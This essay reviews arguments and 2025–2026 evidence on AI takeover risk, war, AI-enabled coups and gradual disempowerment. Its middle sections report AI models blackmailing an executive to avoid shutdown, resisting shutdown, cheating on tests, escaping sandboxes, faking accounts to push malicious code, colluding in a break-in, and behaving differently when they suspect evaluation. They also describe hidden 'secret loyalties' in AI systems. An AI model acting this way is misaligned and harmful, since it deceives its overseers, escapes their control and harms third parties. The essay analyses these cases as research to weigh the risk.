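*The Veto Variable* tries to avoid random goals altogether. It uses premises about an agent's persistence to derive that the human ability to override the agent is a disadvantage to it, whatever its goal. So Gallow's doubts about how to choose goals at random do not apply. But the paper concedes to him that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". This concession is important because an incentive can be too weak to act on. Most employees would sometimes prefer that their manager could not overrule them, but very few do anything drastic about it.

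### Can a small error become a catastrophe?

We could predict that capable AI systems would seek power, and not just that they have an incentive to, if they pursued their goals so thoroughly that even a small mistake in the goal had terrible results. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) sets out conditions under which this would happen.

Marklund and colleagues consider a designer who cares about outcomes but cannot fully describe what makes one good, and so gives the agent a proxy, a simpler objective that approximates the real one. The agent knows its environment well and chooses whatever scores best on the proxy. They compare this agent with two robots that are ignorant in different ways. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen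 objective will rearrange the world into something that almost certainly has little value. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between these two outcomes.

They then prove that, to avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

D / p

bits of information about what the designer really wants. D roughly reflects how much information it takes to pick out one acceptable outcome, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The other quantity, p, is the best chance that a capable agent would have of bringing about any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might turn out to be in. It appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, and so has to provide many alternatives. If D is 1,000 bits and p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least a trillion bits, or about 125 gigabytes. Marklund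 and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far larger. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

Their example of how things could go wrong is an agent that manages the software for an electricity grid. Its proxy rewards it for having few outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because the grid shuts parts of itself down when a sensor detects danger, so the agent makes the sensors less sensitive. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. The less sensitive sensors reduce outages but raise the risk of a catastrophic blackout. The designers could easily have ruled this out if they had thought of it, but they cannot think of every such problem.

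This partly answers Thorstad's demand for an explanation of how mistakes would grow. They would grow if the agent searched so hard for a high score that it found cases where the proxy differs from what the designer wants. The agent wouldn't have to hate people or value anything as strange as paperclips.

However, the main theorem assumes that knowing how good one outcome is gives the agent no information about any other. Human preferences violate this assumption, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike the next. A second theorem allows outcomes to form groups of equal value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be enormous. But this theorem still assumes that learning about one group gives the agent no information about the others. A system trained on much of what people have written about right and wrong may be able to generalise far better than either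 theorem assumes.

The theorems also apply to an agent that relentlessly maximises an objective fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount makes it more useful than acting at random, even with a crude proxy. They do not settle what happens if people keep correcting the objective while the system runs, or whether the results apply to systems that developers train and then freeze before release, which do not explicitly maximise anything in use.

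So the disagreement is largely about what kind of system developers will build. Developers have a strong reason to build systems that pursue outcomes, because they can reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But they also have a strong reason to keep such systems within limits, because an agent that tampers with its own tests is a bad product. The formal results show how Carlsmith's premise about the difficulty of building safe systems could be true, but they give no reason to raise his 40% estimate to nearly 100%. Thorstad's objections give no reason to lower it to nearly zero, either.

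### Would the future under AI be worse?

Carlsmith assigns a 95% probability to the last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, but admits he hasn't thought about it very much. A takeover would obviously be terrible for people alive at the time, but whether it would ruin the long-run future is a separate question, because the AI systems would still exist.

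MacAskill's point about replacement civilisations, in his essay for Forethought, therefore applies more strongly to AI takeover. His 75% discount for other kinds of extinction fits an even chance that another species would rebuild civilisation and, if none did, an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe (1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%). After an AI takeover, the AIs that replaced us would already be here, so a civilisation of some kind is even more likely to continue.

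The long-run value of preventing a takeover is then

p × (H − A),

where p is the reduction in the probability of a takeover, H is the expected value of a future under human control, and A is the expected value of one under AI control. If H is 100 and A is 5, a takeover destroys 95% of the value, and Carlsmith's premise is true. If A is 60, a takeover loses 40, which is an enormous loss but not most of the future's value. If A equals H, longtermists have no reason to prevent a takeover apart from the harm to people alive at the time.

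This argument requires the judgement that A is much lower than H. MacAskill suspects that most readers will agree, but says they cannot then dismiss other judgements of the same kind. Some people think nobody can tell whether a future dominated by the United States would be better or worse than one dominated by China, and conclude that longtermists should concentrate on AI takeover. But they are comparing two civilisations in one case while refusing to do so in the other. They could reply that any two human futures resemble each other more than either resembles an AI future. MacAskill answers that human futures probably differ enormously in value too.

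A might be high for several reasons. AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or might have picked up some human values in training. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith loosely follows, counts new kinds of moral agents as part of "humanity", so a future without humans is not automatically a catastrophe. Some people also hope that all sufficiently intelligent minds will discover the same moral truths and act on them, but Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason for optimism. If a system tries to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will make it better at losing without changing its goal.

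Thorstad's bank robber suggests a better reason to expect A to be low. To take over the world, a system has to care very little about what happens to the people it disempowers, and a system like that is unlikely to build a civilisation in which others do well. If so, the values that make a takeover likely also make its results worse. But some revolutionaries have seized power because they believed they would govern better, and an AI system might do so for the same reason and might be right.

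Carlsmith allows that sharing power with AI systems may turn out to be the right path, and does not claim that humans have a right to rule for ever. But he thinks people should choose that path deliberately, once they understand what they are doing. This gives someone who cannot estimate A a reason to prevent a takeover anyway, because humans can hand over power later if they keep it but cannot take it back once they lose it. The strength of this reason depends on which humans stay in control. If a single dictator controls the AI systems, nobody else will have any say in whether or when to share power.

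## What have recent AI systems shown about the risk of takeover?

Carlsmith and Thorstad disagree partly about the behaviour of capable AI systems, and no such systems existed when Carlsmith wrote in 2021. Companies now give AI agents long tasks with little supervision, and some agents have broken rules in tests and on the open internet. Their behaviour is evidence about whether machines understand what people want and whether they will use harmful means to reach a goal. Internal data from one AI company also bear on the older claim that progress could speed up sharply once AI does much of the research.

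### Understanding goals and adopting them

Language models have made it unlikely that a capable system would fail by taking its instructions too literally, as in Russell's story about the cancer cure. Thorstad cites research suggesting that these models understand morality well, which makes them less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. When he suggested that GPT-4o play the keys-and-chests game by collecting keys and ignoring the chests, it replied that this was a poor strategy because the game gives points for opening chests.

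But a system can know what people want and still do something else. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including Claude Mythos 5 from the AI company Anthropic. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. The attempt did no real-world harm.

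Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the test in simulation and questioned the model about its scope. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to interpret because it often concluded that its targets were simulated. Acting against a target it believed was simulated does not show that it would do the same to a real one. But its reasons for believing this were invalid, and it could answer correctly when the question came up outside the task. It seems to have made this mistake mainly when the correct answer would have required it to stop.

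Anthropic saw related behaviour in early versions of an older model, Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which a user asked the model to rewrite some code, which required deleting files, but forgot to give it the tool for deleting them. The model emptied the files instead. Researchers found that a pattern of internal activity they associate with guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active as it did so. In another test, the model came across the answer in a database it was not supposed to read. It then reported a range of values narrow enough to be right but not narrow enough to look suspicious. Anthropic was fairly confident that in such cases the model was trying to finish the user's task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal of its own.

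Sceptics can fairly say that the early argument about human preferences being too subtle to write down has failed. But the evidence favours those who always distinguished knowing human values from sharing them, because it suggests that a system may not act on what it has learned about those values when doing so gets in the way of a task. The models were, however, pursuing ordinary goals that their users had given them.

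### Blackmail and shutdown

The best-known experiment on harmful means is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues. They gave a model access to the emails of a fictional company. The model could work out from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown, and it made this threat in 96% of runs in one version of the experiment.

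Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models, and some from every developer did harmful things such as blackmail and corporate espionage. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints a passage in which they attributed this to deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion. They also wrote that they knew of no such case outside experiments. The scenario was highly contrived, because they had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goals and because few real inboxes contain both a threat and the means to blackmail the person making it.

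A later experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues was less dramatic but easier to interpret. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) examines it in detail and calls it the most comprehensive assessment of resistance to shutdown so far. The researchers asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a command each time they wanted the next one. Partway through, the models learned that the next use of the command would run a script that shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

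Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if shutdown interrupted its current task. Its resistance fell to 2% only when the researchers told it to put shutdown above all other instructions.

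Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that these results show they would resist when carrying on would lead to an existential catastrophe. Nothing in the experiment was harmful, it involved a single task, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, and their resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the models learned that they were to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, although a system that cared about its own survival should have resisted more.

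Thorstad's reading of this experiment is convincing. The models had conflicting instructions about whether to finish their task, and most of them stopped once the conflict was resolved. People who worry about takeover can still point out that the default rates were highest in the most capable models, and that workplace users won't always phrase their instructions so carefully.

Models sometimes cheat even when their instructions are clear. UK AISI also tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking exercises with clear rules and an intended route to the solution. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five sometimes took shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly prohibited. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview cheated least, in 7.8%. These are minimum figures, because the AI system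 that looked for cheating may have missed some. When the testers later asked about the cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time.

More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and UK AISI concluded that how developers train a model makes a substantial difference. This supports sceptics, because it suggests that developers can train models not to use harmful means and that not every capable agent will end up using them. But it also means that greater capability alone does not make the models behave better.

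### The attack on Hugging Face

By 2026 there were many cases of AI agents acting against their users' intentions outside contrived experiments. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, published a report in May documenting 44 incidents in which agents had done so deliberately. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, these included agents escaping from test environments, making up results and trying to hide what they had done.

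In the most serious known incident, which OpenAI disclosed in July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports an inquiry by three researchers. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them eventually joined the attack.

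The agents were trying to do well in cybersecurity tests, some of which were impossible to pass honestly. They looked for ways to trick the automated grader, and the attack became part of that effort. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the group.

This incident is a clear real-world example of instrumental convergence. Nobody told the agents to acquire power, and they showed no sign of wanting it for its own sake. They sought access to other computers, help from one another and secrecy because these helped them get a good score. The incident therefore supports the second of the three claims that Thorstad distinguishes, that agents will pursue power because it is useful, but it does not show that they would pursue enough power to disempower humanity.

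The incident also weakens one of the more reassuring replies to the takeover argument, that well-behaved AI systems could help people stop the others. About 500 agents did not join the attack, but according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents that did hacked through a series of systems for two months before anyone realised what they were doing. The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because there was too much material for people to read in time. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described the model's analysis as "very credulous", because the agents' own justifications often swayed it. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident that they would have if it had.

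Knowledge of the attack is incomplete. OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, limited it to one week of the agents' activity and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure is a reasonable way to convey alarm, but it is unclear what it measures. The agents were running on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so the company could switch them off once it understood what was happening. To take over, they would have had to find computers of their own, keep them running after people noticed, and defeat every attempt to shut them down. If those steps are much harder than breaking into a company, the agents may have been far less than halfway to takeover.

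METR has investigated how close agents are to the first of those steps, and concluded that agents in use inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge (*Progress Report*, 2026). Starting one is much easier than keeping it going against people who have discovered it and want to stop it. Carlsmith's premises about serious damage and permanent loss of power concern that later struggle, and no incident so far has come close to testing them.

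### Better behaviour or better guesses?

Anthropic's newer models have done much better in one important test. The company put them through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to keep a model away from other systems. It had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and a model could complete most of the tasks only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used credentials or files from outside:

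| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Taken at face value, this drop of more than 90% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 supports the view that developers can fix bad behaviour once they know about it. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how the model will behave in the real world.

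Other testers have also found that models can suspect they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 tests of ability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something about the environment looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

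An extreme example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves in 3.1% of scenarios overall. All its misbehaviour then falls in the other 4%, so it misbehaves in more than three-quarters of the scenarios it takes to be real. The 96% and the 3.1% come from different tests, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this, but the sandbox result alone cannot rule it out.

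Suspicion of being tested seems to have improved behaviour in the blackmail experiment. In a version with instructions to consider whether it was in a test, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was not. Suspicion had the opposite effect in the attack on the software project, where Mythos 5 justified harming its targets by reasoning that they were simulated. A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better in order to pass, or worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

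Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both could have contributed, and a lower score does not show how much each did.

One way around the problem is to monitor what models do in real use, typically by having another AI system read their actions and written reasoning. Monitoring is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent misbehaving are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

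Even a real improvement in behaviour may not reduce the overall risk. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model yet and probably its riskiest, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

### Faster AI research

The later versions of the takeover argument don't depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, but a rapid acceleration would make them more worrying because people would have less time to respond to warnings.

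The best evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November 2026. METR spent about eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes its conclusions at length. On an index that combines the results of many tests, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), making about two years' worth of progress in one.

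Overall, METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research but stressed how uncertain this was.

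METR also cautioned that the index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, some Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for experiments to finish.

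Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish justified the removal by saying that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it might show other developers how to go faster. Still, the result does not look like wishful thinking, since Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

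Outside Anthropic, the research group Epoch AI examined four measures of AI's abilities in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) and found strong evidence that progress had accelerated on three. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning, or "thinking", models. This explanation suggests a less dramatic future than if AI were speeding up its own development, because a new technique can speed up progress only for a while.

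Whether the acceleration continues depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed, and its speed will double again after what would have been two years of progress at the old pace, which now takes one year. If every later doubling requires the same amount of progress, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, and all of them together take less than two years. If each doubling instead requires three times as much progress as the one before, they take one year, then 18 months, then 27 months. The doubling in speed that METR observed could be the start of either sequence.

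METR saw no major bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident, because its view had changed several times as it learned more. It also heard that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people rather than working alone. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's separate judgement that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate Anthropic's research.

A sceptic can therefore say that one company has doubled its pace on tasks that are easy to check, which is far from an explosion. A believer can reply that the feedback loop already exists, because AI is measurably helping to build better AI. Neither the index nor the interviews are evidence about what goals future systems will have. But if two years of progress now fit into one, a government that needs three years to pass a law after a warning will face systems that have advanced by what used to be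 six years of progress.

### How much can evidence change?

Tests that models can recognise still provide evidence, but failing one is stronger evidence than passing one. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would do serious harm to reach its goals if it thought nobody would stop it. Such a model has a 90% chance of passing a safety test, because it will probably recognise the test, while any other model has a 99% chance. A pass then lowers the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to about 18.5%, and a failure raises it to about 71%.

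Anyone who treats a failed safety test as evidence that AI systems are dangerous must treat a pass as at least weak evidence that they are not. Someone who explains away every pass, present or future, by saying that the model was pretending is no longer testing their argument.

The argument from power-seeking makes claims about how AI systems will behave, so evidence like this can strengthen or weaken it. It would have been weaker if the agents that OpenAI tested had all stayed within their rules, and it will weaken if future models behave well for years in real work, under monitors that people have good reason to trust. More attacks like the one on Hugging Face would strengthen it, especially if people struggled to shut down the agents responsible.

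This evidence affects Clarke's general argument much less. Faster AI research makes its first premise, that transformative AI will arrive this century, more probable. But its second premise, that shaping AI is one of humanity's best bets for improving the long-term future, is compatible with both obedient and disobedient systems, because it matters who directs models that obey and how to control models that don't. The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox may show that developers can change how a model behaves, but a test run in 2026 can't show whether such a change will still matter in a thousand years.

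## Do war, seizures of power and gradual loss of control give better arguments?

AI systems can help to ruin the future even if they do exactly what people tell them and never seek power for themselves. Governments could use them to fight a war, a president or the head of a company could use them to take over a country, and institutions could give them so much work that they no longer need people. An argument based on any of these dangers still has to pass the same four tests as any other argument: probability, lasting effects, direction and tractability.

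### War between great powers

In 2018 Garfinkel expected countries to compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, and he listed several ways this could lead to war. AI could quickly make one country stronger relative to another, make attacking easier than defending, or cause a minor clash to escalate by accident. Governments that did not yet understand the technology might misread what a rival was doing with it. AI could also weaken countries from within, through unemployment and inequality, or help small groups of terrorists do a lot of harm.

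Shifts in power can lead to war even if both sides are rational, as the political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995. Suppose country A has a 60% chance of winning a war against country B today, but B is building AI-based weapons that will cut A's chance to 30% in five years. Suppose also that everything they are competing for is worth 100, and that each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting now. If A waits, B can expect 70 − 10 = 60 from a war, so B will not settle for less, and A will get at most 40. A therefore does better by attacking now. B would promise A 50 to prevent the attack, but nothing would make B keep that promise once it was stronger.

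Garfinkel thought these worries plausible and important but had two reservations. One was that hardly anyone had studied them, so nobody could say whether AI would make the world less stable. Researchers have studied them more since then. Fearon and other specialists in international security contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, which the research organisation RAND published. RAND researchers also wrote an article, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, whose message RAND summed up as "don't lose sleep" in a November 2025 newsletter.

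Some of the alarming evidence is also weaker than it looks. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) discusses simulations at King's College London in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time, but argues that AI will not start a nuclear war any time soon. The simulations are a good reason not to let a language model decide whether to launch missiles, but they do not show that any government will give one that decision.

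AI might even prevent some wars. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that most writing on AI and war pays more attention to the risks than to the advantages AI could give states in bargaining. Governments that know more about each other's strength are less likely to blunder into a war that neither wants. But better information could also show a government that now is the best time to attack.

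Garfinkel's other reservation, that a war of medium size by historical standards might not change the distant future at all, is harder to answer. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, yet more people were alive in 1950 than in 1939. Even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, as quoted by The Sociable, examined various ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons and found no plausible way for this to cause human extinction.

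War could still matter in the long run if it happens just as AI is making lock-in possible, because the winner may decide what to lock in. Fear of war also gives governments a reason to use AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. In both cases, the lasting damage comes from another catastrophe that war, or the fear of it, makes more likely, such as a permanent tyranny or a takeover by misaligned systems.

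Suppose AI raises the chance of a great-power war this century by five percentage points, and one such war in twenty would permanently ruin the future. The extra risk of existential catastrophe is then a quarter of a percentage point, which is a twentieth of Carlsmith's original 5% estimate for AI takeover. That would still be a serious risk, but the estimate depends heavily on the one-in-twenty figure, and research on what causes wars does little to establish it.

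The argument does fairly well on direction, because almost everyone agrees that avoiding a great-power war would be good, though it's less clear which AI policies would help. Restricting a rival's access to advanced chips might prevent a dangerous shift in power, or it might provoke the rival to act before it falls behind. The argument also does fairly well on tractability, because governments have decades of experience with arms treaties and crisis hotlines. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that this work now needs people who understand AI.

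### Seizing power with loyal machines

People trying to seize a country have always needed help. When Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Established dictators also depend on soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, who can work slowly, leak plans or change sides.

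Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. A very small group, or even one person, could then take power, and it could happen in an established democracy. They describe three routes:

1. **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a military commander replaces human staff with AI systems that answer only to the person at the top. Eventually nobody is left whose refusal would matter.
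2. **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company builds systems that appear to serve their users but are really loyal to that one person. An army buys military robots that run on these systems. The robots pass every security test and later carry out a coup.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people at an AI company or in government keep the most capable systems to themselves. They use them for planning, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and become more and more powerful until they can stage a coup.

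The routes can also combine. A company whose AI systems do most of its research might get far ahead of its rivals, and only a few people might know what its newest model can do. If one of those people gives the model a secret loyalty, the model can pass that loyalty on to the models it helps to build, including ones the government later buys.

Loyal machines would make a coup easier partly because copies of one AI system would probably act alike. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 50 officers, each of whom has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Now suppose 50 copies of one AI system do the officers' jobs. Since the copies have the same training, they will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that all of them cooperate is close to 90%. The figure for the human officers is too low, because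 people tend to join a coup that seems to be succeeding and a plot can survive a few refusals, but the difference is real. The similarity between copies could also prevent a coup, because if developers successfully train the system to refuse illegal orders, every copy will refuse.

On probability, the argument about seizures of power has an advantage over the one about misaligned AI, because it doesn't require speculation about motive. People have tried to seize power illegally throughout recorded history, and many have succeeded. It is more doubtful whether AI will give them the means. Armies and governments still consist mainly of people, and would have to automate a great deal before a plotter could do without human cooperation. Other factions would probably have advanced AI as well. And the more often people in rich democracies have resisted coups in the past, the greater the difference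 AI would have to make for the next attempt to succeed.

The argument also gives good reason to expect lasting effects, at least if the new rulers can use AI to enforce their wishes indefinitely. But a coup in one country leaves foreign rivals in place, so the whole future is at stake only if that country goes on to dominate the others or can at least resist them for ever. How much value would be lost depends on the ruler. A dictator might leave most people free to live good lives, so a seizure of power may be a smaller loss, on average, than a takeover by AI systems whose goals give no weight to people's welfare.

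Preventing a seizure of power seems clearly good, but it is harder to know how widely to share powerful AI. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that if only a few people control a sufficiently powerful and obedient AI, they can take control of humanity whenever they like. But if many people have such systems, any of them could try to take control. A single government project to develop AI might slow a dangerous race but also make a coup much easier.

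People can at least work on parts of the problem now. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that companies forbid using their systems for coups, audit them for secret loyalties and give several independent groups access to the most capable ones. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that one hidden loyalty cannot affect every system. These measures need a few companies and governments to cooperate, but those may include the people most tempted to misuse the technology.

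### When institutions stop needing people

In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that even slow improvements in AI could eventually lead to a catastrophe in which humans lose their influence, without anyone planning it or any AI system trying to take that influence from them.

Their explanation is that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they depend on people. A company that treats its workers badly enough will lose them. A government needs citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and fight its wars, so it has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI systems can do all this more cheaply, that reason disappears. Some governments that live on oil revenue already show that rulers who need little from their citizens can neglect them, and writers on AI call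 the equivalent danger the "intelligence curse".

The same thing could happen in several areas at once:

- In the economy, companies replace workers and then managers, because competitors that keep slower and more expensive humans lose business.
- In culture, AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, and even provide much of their companionship. Ideas no longer have to keep people alive and productive in order to spread.
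- In politics, officials rely on AI to draft laws, interpret them and carry them out, until voters have little effect on what the state does.

Each change would make the others harder to stop. Companies that profited from automation could lobby for laws allowing more of it. People who spent their days with AI companions might object less to letting AI run a government ministry.

People might not notice how much influence they had lost. If their influence fell by 3% a year, no single year would look like a crisis, but after 75 years only about a tenth would be left. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* makes this point about military AI, warning that people might not detect the small losses until they had already given up their authority. Influence is also far harder to measure than income. Kulveit and colleagues list distinguishing useful help from harmful replacement as a research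 priority.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, suggests how gradual loss of control might begin. People will probably have to compete with people who use AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. If those using assistants are more productive but their work reflects their values less faithfully, a growing share of important work will drift away from what people want, even though humans still nominally do it.

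In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects humans to lose control gradually by default, even if developers learn to make AI systems do what their users want. He thinks people will voluntarily hand over more and more power to AI because each step benefits whoever takes it.

### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the plausible versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave some humans in charge. He guesses that all humans losing power even though researchers have solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

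His main argument is that people who lose their wages do not necessarily lose their wealth, because humans own the companies and the machines. Suppose the economy produces 100 units of income today, 60 as wages and 40 as returns on capital. After full automation it produces 1,000 units, all of them returns on capital. If humans still own all the capital, their total income has grown tenfold. But if the richest tenth own 85% of it, they receive 850 and everyone else shares 150, with nothing for people who own no capital, unless governments tax and redistribute. Economic power would be hugely concentrated, but humans would still hold it.

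Davidson makes similar points about culture and the state. He argues that as long as people have the money, they decide which culture sells, even if machines make all of it. He also finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power against their will. There are only a few dozen such leaders, and aligned AI advisers could honestly warn them that they were going to lose power and help them reach an agreement to prevent it.

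A defender of the argument can reply that AI aligned with a company or ministry need not be aligned with the people in it. A company's AI might promote the company's growth as intended while shareholders understand less each year about what the AI is doing. Wealth also protects people only as long as courts and police enforce their property rights, and a state that no longer needs its citizens may stop enforcing them.

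Davidson also tries to build the strongest version of the argument. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, selling systems that are slightly misaligned but do not seek power. Businesses that tolerate the misalignment grow faster, and people adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the long-term harms. A sensible minority holds out, but its share of the world's wealth keeps shrinking. He finds this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but less worrying than a coup or power-seeking AI.

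Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the story of gradual loss of control includes only feedback that makes things worse. In that story, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, whereas people have usually argued, organised and fought over new technologies. The expectation of advanced AI could provoke such a conflict before the technology arrives. That makes a smooth decline less likely, although a violent conflict over AI might be worse.

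This objection is good for the early stages but weaker later on, because ordinary people's opposition has often worked by withholding something their rulers needed. Workers can't exert pressure by striking if machines do the work, and soldiers can't protect a crowd by refusing to fire if robots have replaced them. The same problem limits Davidson's suggestion that people can wait and deal with gradual disempowerment as it emerges. They will understand it better later, and AI may help them respond, but they may also have less bargaining power.

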